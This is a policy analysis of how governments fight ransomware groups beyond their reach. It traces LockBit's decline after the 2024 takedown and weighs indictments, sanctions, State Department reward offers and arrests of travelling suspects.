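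LockBit filled its new leak site mostly with old victims. Trend Micro examined the 95 victims posted there in the first weeks and found that LockBit had attacked more than two-thirds of them before the seizure. Others had already appeared on the leak sites of rival groups, mainly ALPHV's. In the three weeks after the takedown, Trend Micro found only one small cluster of new attacks, aimed at South Korea. The demand in one negotiation was just $2,800.

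Counts over a longer period also show a large fall. In *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*, another vendor, Intel 471, counted 154 victims on the new site up to 16 May 2024, compared with 268 a year earlier. At least 48 of the 154 were duplicates, and excluding them makes the fall about 60 percent. The NCA reported that the monthly average of LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent. It was judging its own operation, but the vendors' figures also show a decline.

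The NCA's other measure, a drop from 194 affiliates to 69 active ones, is harder to interpret. The 194 include everyone who had joined by February 2024, even those who never attacked anyone. LockBitSupp said he had searched for infiltrators after the seizure and removed affiliates who had never brought in a ransom. There were 114 of these, so if he removed them all, only 80 affiliates would have remained, and most of the drop could have been his own doing. The NCA also observed that less skilled affiliates now seemed to be carrying out the attacks, which is better evidence that LockBit had lost people it wanted to keep.

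LockBit's income also fell. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated the drop at almost 80 percent, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025).

### The 2025 leak of LockBit's own data

In December 2024 LockBitSupp launched version 4.0 and advertised it by promising recruits a Lamborghini. Anyone could now join for $777, without vetting. On 7 May 2025, a year after police named Khoroshev, someone broke into the new affiliate system, left a message telling LockBit not to do crime, and published the system's database. The data covered 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

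Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, checked the leaked records against Bitcoin's public ledger and compared them with the figures the NCA had published from the earlier system.

| | Before the takedown (June 2022 to February 2024) | Version 4.0 (December 2024 to April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Affiliates who built an attack | 148 | 54 |
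| Affiliates who negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Affiliates who received a ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Share of attack-builders who received a ransom | 54% | 19% |

Gray and colleagues report a steeper decline, from 54 percent to 11.5 percent, in what they call the share of compromised victims who paid. But they got the first figure by dividing the 80 affiliates who were paid by the 148 affiliates who built attacks. They treat the 148 as a number of attacks, whereas the NCA found that affiliates had built more than 7,000. They got the second figure by dividing 18 paying victims by 156 successful attacks. Comparing affiliates with affiliates, as in the last row of the table, gives a fall of about two-thirds.

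Even that comparison probably overstates the damage somewhat, because affiliates in the first column had up to 20 months to collect a ransom, while those in the second had at most four. LockBitSupp also insisted that the hackers had reached only a minor "lite" system, so he may have had better affiliates elsewhere.

The money is easier to compare. The 18 victims paid about $2.46 million in total, or a little under $600,000 a month. Before the takedown, LockBit had collected at least $120 million in about four years, or roughly $2.4 million a month. The monthly total therefore fell by about three-quarters, close to the Chainalysis estimate. One payment of $2.1 million made up most of the later total, and without it LockBit's affiliates together would have collected less than $100,000 a month. Smeets found only eight payments in the leaked data.

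The damage to LockBit's reputation may not have caused all of this. Ransomware victims in general had become less willing to pay, and the sanctions on Khoroshev gave LockBit's victims a legal reason to refuse even if they believed its promises. A group that admits anyone for $777 will also attract people who are bad at extortion. Gray and colleagues suspect that LockBitSupp lowered the entry requirements because the takedown had driven away his best affiliates. If they are right, the weak recruits were also a result of the takedown.

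### Version 5.0 and the 2026 counts

LockBitSupp announced LockBit 5.0 on RAMP in early September 2025, on the group's sixth anniversary, and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. He also asked the XSS forum to let him back in. Its administrator put the request to a vote, and the members rejected it.

Check Point found at least a dozen organisations hit by LockBit ransomware that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers*. Half were attacked with version 5.0 and half with version 3.0. The tools for building version 3.0 leaked in 2022, so criminals with no connection to LockBit could have carried out the version 3.0 attacks.

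Check Point counted 79 victims on LockBit's leak site in the last quarter of 2025 and 163 in the first quarter of 2026, when LockBit was the fourth most active group. LockBit listed 85 of the 163 in January, 33 in February and 45 in March. Together they made up about 8 percent of the total for all groups, roughly a third of LockBit's share before the takedown. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) described the comeback as confirmed but warned that some of the listings might be recycled or invented.

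Americans also made up a smaller share of LockBit's victims, about a fifth in early 2026 compared with more than half at one time, while Italy, Brazil and Turkey had larger shares. Check Point suspects that LockBit was avoiding countries whose police pursue ransomware groups aggressively, but says that it may simply have attracted affiliates from other regions. If it was avoiding them, the takedown helped protect American companies partly by shifting attacks to companies in countries such as Brazil.

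LockBit's rise did not last. It listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had dropped out of the top ten by the third, according to Check Point's newest count, reported in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). The open tracking site RansomLook recorded 18 new LockBit listings in the 30 days to 22 August (*Lockbit5*). Check Point counted 1,042 victims across all groups in August, so LockBit's share was probably around 2 percent.

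Nearly all of these figures come from vendors and are based on what criminals choose to publish. Victims who pay promptly may never appear on a leak site, and a group can list invented victims. Leak sites are therefore a poor measure of income, and there is no equivalent of the 2025 leak to show what LockBit 5.0 has earned.

### Lasting damage or a delayed return

Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, recommend judging a takedown partly by how long its effects last and how easily the criminals can reverse them. The police may have done lasting damage to LockBit's brand, leaving LockBitSupp to try to revive it without much success. Alternatively, they may only have delayed its return, because the leader remained free in Russia and could keep releasing new versions until one worked.

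The first view, that the takedown ruined LockBit's brand, is hard to reconcile with the group's rise to fourth place in early 2026, two years later. The best explanation is that January's total was unusual. Check Point thinks it probably reflected access to victims' networks that affiliates had built up before the launch, and LockBit had padded its leak site in the past. But this doesn't explain why the number of listings rose again in March. At least some affiliates were evidently willing to work under the LockBit name.

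People who hold the second view have to explain why LockBit then declined while ransomware as a whole was booming. In the third quarter of 2026, ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims, the most on record, and 42 groups listed victims for the first time. There was clearly plenty of work and plenty of people to do it, but they were going to other groups. Researchers cited by Pogorelec suggest that affiliates who left after the takedown had formed new partnerships and saw no reason to go back.

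The evidence up to November 2026 fits lasting damage better than recovery. Emotet also returned after a takedown, but its customers mainly needed to know that the software worked. LockBit had working software again within days, but more than two and a half years later it still has not recovered its position.

LockBit's decline probably had causes besides the police operation. LockBitSupp had already fallen out with two major forums, and Trend Micro thought the brand was stagnating in 2023. In 2025, hackers humiliated him again by publishing his database. But none of these setbacks seems large enough to explain why genuine attacks fell so suddenly in February 2024.

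Damaging a brand also has a limited effect because the people behind it can start another one. Ransomware groups in trouble usually rebrand, though LockBitSupp has kept the old name. A new name might win back some affiliates, but the charges and sanctions against Khoroshev would still apply.

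## Public indictments and sanctions against people out of reach

At a September 2025 meeting of RUSI, a London think tank, former US officials said the reason for naming individuals is that a ransomware group can change its name overnight, but its leader still has the same face and most of the same contacts. Governments can name someone through an indictment, whose charges prosecutors must be ready to prove at trial, or through sanctions, which need no trial and mainly restrict the people who might pay him.

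### What an indictment requires and permits

In the United States, prosecutors take their evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in private, and must persuade a majority that there is probable cause to believe the suspect committed the crime. They must also be ready to prove it beyond reasonable doubt if he ever appears in court. Hinck and Maurer (2020) point out in *Persistent Enforcement* that officials usually act on weaker evidence than this in national security matters. Much of what a government knows about foreign hackers comes from spying. Prosecutors often can't use it, because a court wouldn't admit it or because using it would reveal how the spies got it.

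An indictment also has to accuse particular people, which takes time. The FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures in 2014 without naming anyone. American prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, almost four years later.

After an indictment, prosecutors can get an arrest warrant and ask any country the suspect visits to extradite him. They can also ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice, a request for police worldwide to look out for him. Charges can also help police seize his property and online accounts, although a warrant alone is often enough.

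British prosecutors rarely charge foreign hackers, because they want a reasonable chance of putting the suspect on trial. Britain names them through sanctions instead, according to *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce* (MacColl, 2025), a report on a workshop of 35 officials, lawyers, negotiators and other specialists. On 13 July 2026, for example, Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, including people associated with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals information from infected computers, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

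### Keeping the charge secret or publishing it

An indictment can stay sealed for years while police wait for the suspect to travel. American prosecutors charged an Iranian hacker, Nima Golestaneh, in November 2013 and kept the charges sealed until December 2015, after Turkey had arrested him and handed him over.

Police may have to let a suspect go without a charge. In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to the Netherlands and parked a rental car outside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog. The car was full of equipment for breaking into the watchdog's wireless network (Machtiger 2022, *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*). The Dutch detained the men and put them on a plane to Moscow. American prosecutors did not indict them until that October. Hinck and Maurer think the Dutch probably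 sent them home instead of extraditing them because the Americans had no sealed charges ready. But the men had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch government said it was not running a criminal inquiry, so it might have sent them home even if charges had been ready.

Publishing a charge warns the suspect, but it also lets prosecutors identify him to his associates, show other companies how he broke in, and give other governments a reason to sanction him. Whether to publish depends mainly on whether he travels. Waiting is worthwhile if he takes holidays abroad, where he could be arrested, but a warning does little harm if he never leaves Russia.

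### The charges and sanctions against Khoroshev

On 7 May 2024, American prosecutors published charges against Dmitry Khoroshev, a suspect they didn't expect to arrest soon. The indictment has 26 counts, two of conspiracy, eight of damaging computers and sixteen of extortion, which together carry a maximum of 185 years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, Khoroshev personally received at least $100 million, his 20 percent share of at least $500 million in ransoms. In February, the department had put the total at just over $120 million. If the higher figure is right, LockBit's monthly income had fallen by more than 90 percent by early 2025. The lower figure implies a fall of three-quarters.

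Prosecutors also used the charges to embarrass him in front of other criminals, including his own affiliates. In February police had only hinted that LockBitSupp was talking to them, but prosecutors now alleged that he had contacted police after the takedown and offered his services if they would identify his competitors. According to a prosecutor's statement from the U.S. Department of Justice, he asked, "Give me the names of my enemies."

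LockBit denied that the authorities had the right man. In a message reported in Protos' *US sanctions Russian ransomware leader, offers $10M reward*, the group accused the FBI of bluffing and expressed pity for the real Dmitry. But the Treasury had published a Bitcoin address along with his name, so people who had done business with LockBitSupp could check the address against their own records.

The sanctions took effect the same day, with the usual asset freeze and ban on dealings. The U.S. Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) also warns that a foreign bank could lose access to the American banking system if it knowingly handled a significant transaction for Khoroshev. He probably kept little money in American banks, so the freeze may have cost him almost nothing. The ban on paying him mattered more because his income came from victims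 abroad.

### How sanctions make a ransom harder to pay

Khoroshev took a share of each ransom, so anyone who paid LockBit after 7 May 2024 had reason to think some of the money would reach a sanctioned man. Sanctions that name only one person can therefore make a whole group "unpayable", as MacColl puts it.

The legal risk is considerable on paper. According to the law firm Akerman, companies that arrange ransom payments in the United States face strict liability, so the government can fine them without proving they knew who would get the money. In Britain, breaching sanctions can lead to prison. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) treats a victim more leniently if it has taken steps such as reporting the attack. OFSI can also license a payment that would otherwise be illegal, but it says in its guidance that it is unlikely to do so for a ransom.

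Victims can rarely be sure whom they are paying. Most hire a specialist firm, which compares the attacker's cryptocurrency address, chat account, software and writing style with those of known criminals. Participants in the workshop compared the final decision to "rolling the dice". One firm refused to make a payment because it believed a share would go to a sanctioned person, and the client found another firm to make it.

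Nobody had been fined for such a payment by April 2025. OFSI told The Record that it had received no reports of ransoms going to people on the British cyber sanctions list. This could mean that victims have stopped paying sanctioned criminals, or that those who pay don't report it. The case of the client who changed firms suggests that at least some payments go unreported.

Fear of a penalty still seems to affect decisions. Negotiators at the workshop described victims hesitating to pay, and some firms refused risky payments. MacColl cautions that careful firms were more likely to attend. Even so, a law that has never been enforced can reduce ransoms if insurers, lawyers and payment firms don't want to risk being the first penalized under it.

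Governments could make payment harder still by sanctioning a group's ransomware instead of its members. They have mostly avoided this because a victim might then have no legal way to recover its files. ProPublica noted that the United States had not sanctioned the Conti group, although Conti had attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected over $150 million. In February 2023 the United States and Britain took the narrower step of sanctioning seven people from Conti and the TrickBot network.

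### Escaping a sanctioned name

After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, its members got around the sanctions by switching from their own ransomware operation to working as affiliates of other groups, using those groups' software. Victims saw another name on the ransom note and had no obvious reason to suspect Evil Corp. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya describe how attackers exploit such confusion over names to keep getting paid.

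Evil Corp's new partners had to take part in the deception. LockBit had a good commercial reason to deny working with Evil Corp, because admitting it would have scared off victims who wanted to pay. So a known Evil Corp member might find it harder to rent ransomware, though the workshop participants could not tell whether the group's income had fallen much. Britain sanctioned 16 Evil Corp members in October 2024 (Reuters, *UK sanctions cyber-crime gang it says Russia charged with attacking NATO*).

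Sanctions on an individual still apply when he joins another group. Ivan Kondratiev, a LockBit affiliate, also had ties to the groups REvil, RansomEXX and Avaddon, according to the U.S. Treasury's *United States Sanctions Affiliates of Russia-Based LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024). Any ransom paid to a group he works with now involves a sanctioned person. But this affects a victim's decision only if the victim knows he is involved, and groups hide their members' identities. Individual sanctions therefore work best against the known leader of a well-known group and worst against an affiliate who moves quietly between groups.

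Sanctions may also have helped break up the large groups, with mixed results for victims. Some workshop participants thought small groups and criminals working alone were less likely to supply a working decryption program and more willing to use aggressive threats. Negotiators also have no record of how a nameless attacker treated earlier victims.

### How often public charges lead to arrests

Hinck and Maurer compiled the best-known figures on what happens to hackers after the United States publishes charges against them. They counted at least 24 cases since 2014, with 195 counts against 93 foreigners. Seven cases were against Chinese hackers, seven against Iranians, six against Russians, three against Syrians and one against a North Korean. Police had arrested five or six of the 93 people, about 6 percent.

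These were state-linked hackers and online propagandists, many of them serving officers, so the figure is a poor guide to ransomware criminals. A military hacker has his government's protection and may seldom travel without its permission. Most of the people police did catch came from outside government. Canada arrested Su Bin, who worked for a small aerospace firm and passed information to Chinese military hackers, and Karim Baratov, a criminal who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo.

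Ordinary criminals seem easier to catch. By May 2024 the United States had charged six people over LockBit, and two of them were in custody. That third is well above 6 percent, though six people are too few for a reliable rate.

The 6 percent figure is also biased because it leaves out charges that were still sealed, and prosecutors are more likely to publish a charge when they have little hope of an arrest. Prosecutors had published seven of the 24 cases since August 2018, so those suspects had had little time to travel somewhere they could be arrested.

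Using a narrower definition, Machtiger later counted fifteen indictments of state-affiliated hackers. A database he cites lists 155 suspected state operations against American targets between 2005 and 2020. Some indictments cover several operations, but most operations evidently led to no public charge.

### What prosecutors want when they cannot make an arrest

If so few suspects reach court, prosecutors need other reasons to charge them. Hinck and Maurer distinguish several, and the cases they describe give some idea of how well each works.

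| Aim | How a public charge might help | What happened in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Establish who was responsible | Gives outsiders detailed evidence to examine | The charges against Park supported the FBI's disputed claim that North Korea had hacked Sony |
| Respond to victims | Shows that the government has acted | Prosecutors charged Iranians in 2016 after large banks demanded a public response |
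| Disrupt hired hackers | Makes them less useful to the state that employs them | The Chinese company Boyusec disbanded a month after charges against three employees |
| Put pressure on a government | Raises the diplomatic cost of further attacks | China agreed in 2015 to stop hacking companies for commercial gain, but the deal later broke down |
| Establish international rules | Gives allies a specific act to condemn | Twelve allies joined American criticism of Chinese hacking in December 2018 |

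Machtiger's summary of the arguments in favour overlaps with this list but gives more weight to deterrence, the chance of an eventual arrest, and the use of charges to justify sanctions. The last two matter most for ransomware. Few people doubt that LockBit is a criminal group, so using an indictment to establish responsibility is less useful than it is in a dispute between governments.

Public charges can also reveal how investigators gather evidence, and other states can retaliate. Russia imposed sanctions on American justice officials for their role in bringing the hacker Roman Seleznev to the United States from the Maldives. Hinck and Maurer also worry that repeated charges without consequences will become less effective.

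### Whether naming hackers deters them

Nguyen (2022) argues in detail in a doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, that charges can deter hackers even when a trial is unlikely, depending on the hacker's motive. Hackers who want prestige lose it when a foreign court brands them criminals, and those who want excitement may decide that the fun is no longer worth the shame. Nguyen finds that charges tend not to deter hackers who want money, because they can still make it.

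The evidence comes from case studies. Chinese attacks on American companies fell steeply around the time of the first American charges against Chinese officers, in May 2014. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals money for the state, carried on after the charges against Park. Immediately after prosecutors published charges in November 2018 against two Iranians who ran the SamSam ransomware, the two men stopped their attacks.

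SamSam is the most relevant case for ransomware and also the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Nguyen classifies the two Iranians as thrill-seekers, yet they demanded bitcoin from hospitals and from the city of Atlanta. If they were after money, they are profit-seekers who stopped, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. With so few cases, reclassifying one can change the conclusion. The Treasury also sanctioned two other Iranians that month and, for the first time, published the Bitcoin addresses of people it had sanctioned. The hackers may have stopped because their ransoms had become harder to convert to cash.

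The Chinese decline also has several possible causes. Canada arrested Su Bin a month after the indictment, and later reporting suggests that Chinese officials took the arrest more seriously. In 2015 the United States prepared sanctions, and the two countries' presidents reached their agreement that September. By early 2018 researchers were reporting that Chinese theft of trade secrets was rising again. Some thought the theft had passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

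Critics doubt that charges deter hackers much. Machtiger quotes two who called the policy of charging them "a magnificent failure" because state hacking continued. Pruitt's *Indictments Don't Deter Cyberattacks, So Why Does the U.S. Keep Using Them?* (2021) took a similar view after the United States charged six more Russian officers. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told TechTarget that low-level hackers might have to give up trips to Disneyland but would otherwise notice little, though he thought the published evidence was useful. Russia has sometimes praised intelligence officers whom the United States has named.

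Adam Hickey, then a Justice Department official, defended the policy by asking what message foreign hackers would take from silence, according to SC Media. This is a good reason to bring charges, but it doesn't show that charges reduce hacking. Hinck and Maurer fall between the two sides, concluding that charges had not put enough pressure on hostile states to make them stop. They compare the policy to the constant effort of policing organised crime.

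Nguyen and the former officials at the RUSI meeting also disagree about when to impose sanctions. Nguyen argues that imposing them too early weakens an indictment, because a hacker who has already suffered the penalty has nothing more to fear. The officials thought sanctions worked best alongside charges and other measures. The officials have the better argument for a ransomware leader, because sanctions can reduce his income whether or not he fears them, and victims can legally pay him until he is sanctioned.

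### Why the effect is hard to measure

LockBit shows how hard it is to separate the effects of different measures. Chainalysis estimated that its income fell by almost 80 percent, but by then police had seized its servers, embarrassed it on its own leak site, named its leader and made it risky to pay him. We can't observe how much its income would have fallen if police had seized the servers but kept the leader's name secret.

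Officials also tend to act against a group when it is doing the most damage, so its attacks are likely to decline at some point anyway. If they do fall, the members may have given up or started working under another name. Deterrence is even harder to see among people who considered joining a group and decided against it, because they don't appear in the attack figures.

MacColl suggests that this may not matter, since governments intend the measures to work together. But it does matter to a government that can use only some of them and has to decide which are worth the effort. There is little official research to help. RUSI's *Disrupting Organised Crime* singles out a 2007 study by the US Treasury's sanctions office of how sanctions affected 21 major Colombian drug traffickers, and notes that governments have produced few like it since.

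## Reward offers for information

A suspect's associates can learn who he is from a public charge, and a reward gives them a reason to help catch him. The United States offers up to $10 million each for information on several ransomware leaders. An informant must wait until his information leads to a particular result, usually an arrest, and even then he is paid only if the Secretary of State approves.

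### What the law pays for

The legal basis is the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*. Congress created the programme in 1984 to fight terrorism, then added drug trafficking in 1986, transnational organised crime in 2013 and hacking directed by a foreign government in 2017. The law's definition of organised crime includes any offence that is punishable by at least four years in prison, involves another country and is committed for money or another material benefit, so ransomware qualifies.

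The State Department offers rewards for information about hackers under two programmes. The Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program covers criminal gangs, while Rewards for Justice, the older terrorism programme, covers hackers who work for a foreign government. The department can pay for the name or location of a government hacker even if nobody arrests him. For gang members, it usually requires an arrest or conviction, in any country. But the statute lets it pay for information that identifies or locates a gang's leader, disrupts the gang's finances or helps to break it up.

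These alternatives are useful against a safe haven because they don't require an arrest. In February 2024 the department offered up to $10 million for identifying or locating LockBit's leaders. An informant who supplied LockBitSupp's real name could have qualified even if LockBitSupp never left Russia. In May, after police had named Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBitSupp, the department added an offer of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. That reward can be paid only if Khoroshev travels or Russia starts cooperating.

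Almost anyone can claim a reward, including an accomplice, because the statute does not exclude criminals. It does exclude American and foreign officials who supply information as part of their job. The department's notices are stricter. *Reward Offers Of Up To $11 Million Under The Transnational Organized Crime* (Pigott, 2025) rules out all government officials and employees. This shuts out potential informants in Russia, where security officers are among the people most likely to know where a hacker lives and when he plans to go abroad.

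### How a tip becomes a payment

An informant first has to contact the Americans without anyone noticing. For LockBit, the FBI accepted tips by email and on the messaging apps Telegram and Signal, according to *Reward Offers for Information on LockBit Leaders and Designating Affiliates* (2024). For Khoroshev, it added Tox, an encrypted chat system with no central server. The State Department also set up a Tor site for anonymous tips about LockBit, as Security Affairs' *US GOV OFFERS A REWARD OF UP TO $15M FOR INFO* reported. People outside the United States can instead visit an American embassy, though a Russian hacker might reasonably fear being seen entering the one in Moscow.

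These channels conceal the message, but the arrest itself can expose the informant. If only three people knew that a suspect was flying to Thailand and police arrest him at the airport, he will suspect those three.

After the arrest, the informant depends on the agency or embassy he dealt with to ask the State Department for payment. According to the U.S. State Department's *Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program (TOCRP) Program Overview* (2023), an interagency committee must agree on the amount before the Secretary approves it. The Attorney General must also consent if the case falls under American criminal law. The maximum reward in organised crime cases is $25 million.

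The State Department OIG's *Audit of the Process To Approve, Disburse, and Report Rewards for Justice* (2017) describes how Rewards for Justice approves and pays rewards. The program's committee has 13 members, including the CIA and the FBI, who vote first on whether to pay and then on how much. In a case that ended in an arrest, they consider how much the information helped, how serious the crime was, and how much danger the informant and his family faced. The money normally goes to the agency that nominated the informant, which passes it to him and gets a signed receipt.

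An informant who gets no reward has no remedy, because the statute makes the Secretary's decision final and bars courts from reviewing it. Security Boulevard's *US Offers Bounty for Tips on State-Sponsored Cybercrime* (2021) cites *Karr v. Kerry* (2014) on this point and warns that people who take the risk of cooperating "might get zilch."

### The offers up to 2026

The offers have grown larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive* announced up to $3 million for information on Evgeniy Bogachev, who allegedly helped run a botnet that stole bank details. Offers for ransomware leaders are now typically $10 million. Hogan Lovells' *US State Department combats cybercrime with million dollar reward offers* describes two offers for the ALPHV group that closely match the two for LockBit.

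| Target | Announced | Maximum | Information must lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evgeniy Bogachev | 2015 | $3 million | Arrest or conviction |
| Mikhail Matveev | May 2023 | $10 million | Arrest or conviction |
| Leaders of LockBit | February 2024 | $10 million | Identification or location |
| Any other LockBit participant | February 2024 | $5 million | Arrest or conviction |
| Leaders of ALPHV | February 2024 | $10 million | Identification or location |
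| Dmitry Khoroshev | May 2024 | $10 million | Arrest |
| Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, of Nefilim and two other groups | September 2025 | $10 million | Arrest or conviction |
| Other leaders of the same three groups | September 2025 | $1 million | Arrest or conviction |

The offer for Tymoshchuk, a Ukrainian, was still open in October 2026, when an American court sentenced his co-conspirator Artem Stryzhak to 70 months in prison. The $11 million in the title of *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* (Pogorelec, 2026) evidently combines the last two rows of the table. Earlier in 2026, American prosecutors charged a group of alleged Russian hackers over ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure and offered a reward for information about them, according to *US unseals charges, offers reward for info on alleged Russian hackers* (iTnews).

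Larger totals tend to mix criminals with government hackers. Mamrov (2026), in *Госдеп США предлагает более 100 млн долларов за информацию о якобы хакерах*, an article on the Russian state news site Vesti, counts more than $100 million in American offers for 13 Russians and four groups. The list includes people accused of sabotage with the WhisperGate and Triton malware, as well as the operators of Media Land, a hosting company accused of serving cybercriminals. In September 2026 the State Department also offered $10 million for the whereabouts of Amir Yaryab, who allegedly leads the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Greig (2026), in *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*.

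### What the government has actually paid

The best public figures are for drug traffickers. By January 2019 the narcotics programme had paid more than $130 million to 129 people and helped to catch 73 major traffickers. That is about $1 million per informant and $1.8 million per trafficker, compared with a usual ceiling of $5 million per trafficker. BloombergQuint's *America's Multimillion-Dollar Bounty Program Just for Drug Lords* found a similar average over one five-year period, when 33 people received almost $32 million, although some received as much as $5 million. *U.S. brings narcotics traffickers to justice* (Monsen, 2025) puts the programme's total at $170 million by April 2025.

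Rewards for Justice had paid more than $200 million to over 100 people by July 2021, according to *Rewards for Justice Reward Offer for Information on Foreign Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021). The 19 payments that auditors examined, all for terrorism cases between 2013 and 2015, averaged $1.2 million.

None of these totals separates out cybercrime, but two of them suggest that the organised-crime programme paid little in its early years. Some time after January 2019, VOA reported that the narcotics and organised-crime programmes had paid just over $135 million combined. The narcotics programme alone had already paid more than $130 million, so the organised-crime programme had probably paid less than $10 million by then for everything it covers, from wildlife trafficking to ransomware. It may have paid much more since, because most of the $10 million ransomware offers are recent.

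The record is hard to check because the department keeps informants' identities confidential and its reports to Congress on individual payments can be classified. The auditors found that the department followed its own approval rules for all 19 payments but failed to report 13 of them to Congress and reported the other six late.

A reward programme may still be working even if it pays out little. American Crime Stoppers programmes, which pay for anonymous tips about local crimes, sometimes hand over only 15 to 20 percent of the rewards available, according to MPR News' *Do cash rewards for crime tips work?* (2019). They measure their success by the cases that tips help to close, whether or not anyone collects the money.

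### The reward for the author of Sasser

A reward from Microsoft led to one of the best-known arrests of this kind. In May 2004 a program called Sasser was copying itself between Windows computers around the world. Informants in Germany asked Microsoft whether it would pay for the author's name, and the company agreed to pay $250,000 if he was convicted. Within days German police arrested Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old student. A German court convicted him in July 2005, and Microsoft paid two informants.

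The informants needed only to supply a name, because Jaschan lived in a country whose police were willing to act on it. If he had lived in Russia and Russian police had ignored the tip, Microsoft would have known who he was, but the informants would have earned nothing. They would also have been living in the same country as the man they had informed on, without police they could rely on.

### The informant's choice

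Someone who cares only about money and safety should inform if

*p* × *R* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the informant's chance of being paid, *R* is the reward, *q* is the chance that the gang or the protecting state discovers him, and *C* is the harm he would suffer if discovered, including prison or violence, expressed in money.

In an example with invented numbers, an accomplice in Russia could help police catch a leader who rarely travels. The accomplice thinks he has a 5 percent chance of being paid and a 20 percent chance of being discovered, and he would need at least $5 million to make up for being discovered.

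| Invented case | Expected reward (*p* × *R*) | Expected cost (*q* × *C*) | Worth informing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million offer | 5% × $10m = $500,000 | 20% × $5m = $1 million | No |
| Offer doubled to $20 million | 5% × $20m = $1 million | 20% × $5m = $1 million | Breaks even |
| $10 million offer, informant moved abroad first | 5% × $10m = $500,000 | 4% × $5m = $200,000 | Yes |
| $10 million for a name, no arrest needed | 30% × $10m = $3 million | 20% × $5m = $1 million | Yes |

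Doubling the offer achieves little because the informant will probably never collect it. Each extra million dollars is worth $50,000 to him, the same as cutting his risk of discovery by one percentage point. The legal maximum for organised crime, $25 million, would be worth $1.25 million to him, which would not be enough if his risk of discovery were above 25 percent. Moving him to safety reduces his expected loss from discovery, which is the larger side of the inequality.

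Relocation is harder to arrange than the table suggests. It helps most if it happens before police act on the information, but the statute authorises protection for informants and their families "in connection with the payment of the reward", which may come years later. Rewards for Justice advertises only "possible relocation". An informant who moves is also certain to lose his income and may lose his country. In the example he gains $300,000 on average by informing, so he would stay if he valued what he would leave behind at more than that. The statute offers no immunity from prosecution, so an accomplice who moves to the United States needs a separate deal with prosecutors.

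This makes the people closest to a ransomware leader the hardest to recruit. They know the most and often earn the most. Many LockBit affiliates had never received a ransom and had good reason to feel cheated, but few of them probably knew much about Khoroshev. A money launderer or former partner who already lives in a cooperating country is a better prospect, because he may know something useful and can go to the local police.

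Governments can also make payment more likely by paying for identification, as in the last row of the table, and by building a reputation for keeping promises. In a 2014 report by The Guardian, Colombian informants who had helped catch or kill drug traffickers complained that the United States had not paid them. Alexandra Natapoff, a law professor who studies informants, warned that such promises eventually stop working if people no longer believe them. The criminologist Arthur Lurigio, who helped evaluate Crime Stoppers in its early years, told MPR News that getting a reward mattered more to informants than its exact size. Those were small payments for local tips, but the finding suggests that paying reliably may do more to attract informants than adding a few million dollars to the advertised reward.

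### Distrust inside the group

A reward could also damage a gang even if nobody informs on it. Once the government offers $10 million, the leader has to consider that any of his associates might inform on him. He can tell them less, vet recruits more slowly, expel people he suspects, or cancel a trip that someone else knows about. Each precaution makes the business less efficient, and the government pays nothing unless someone informs.

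The fear is plausible, since Khoroshev allegedly offered his services to police in return for his rivals' names. But there is very little evidence of how much a reward adds to it. LockBitSupp searched for infiltrators in 2024, but the takedown would have made him suspicious even without a reward. BloombergQuint reported that drug traffickers were betraying their bosses more often, but only suggested the narcotics rewards as one possible reason. Even for Crime Stoppers, Lurigio thinks the effect of the money can't be isolated, because both the tips and the payments are anonymous.

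A better test would compare a gang's private messages before and after a reward offer that came without a takedown or new charges. Such cases are rare because American officials usually announce rewards alongside other measures, as they did with Khoroshev.

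## Arresting suspects when they travel

Most of the American reward offers pay only after an arrest, and police usually can't arrest a suspect until he leaves his safe haven. Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman, left his on 21 March 2021, when he flew by private jet to Sion, in Switzerland, on his way to a family holiday in Zermatt. Swiss police detained him on arrival at the request of the United States, according to IamExpat's *Russia and US demand extradition of man arrested in Switzerland*.

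American prosecutors accused Klyushin and four other Russians of hacking to steal confidential information about listed companies and making tens of millions of dollars by trading on it. His company, M13, sold media monitoring and cybersecurity services and listed the Russian presidential administration as a customer. The Russian government wanted him back, so his case went through every stage possible between an airport arrest and a trial.

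### From the airport to the courtroom

Police first need to know that the suspect is coming, which they might learn from airline records, an intercepted message or an informant. In November 2025 Thai police arrested Denis Obrezko, a Russian, on the island of Phuket after the FBI told them he was travelling there, according to Michigan Public (2025). They arrested him a week after he landed (Sharman, Regan and Lyngaas, *Russian alleged cyber-hacker faces extradition to US after arrest in Thailand*), so he might have got home if his trip had been shorter.

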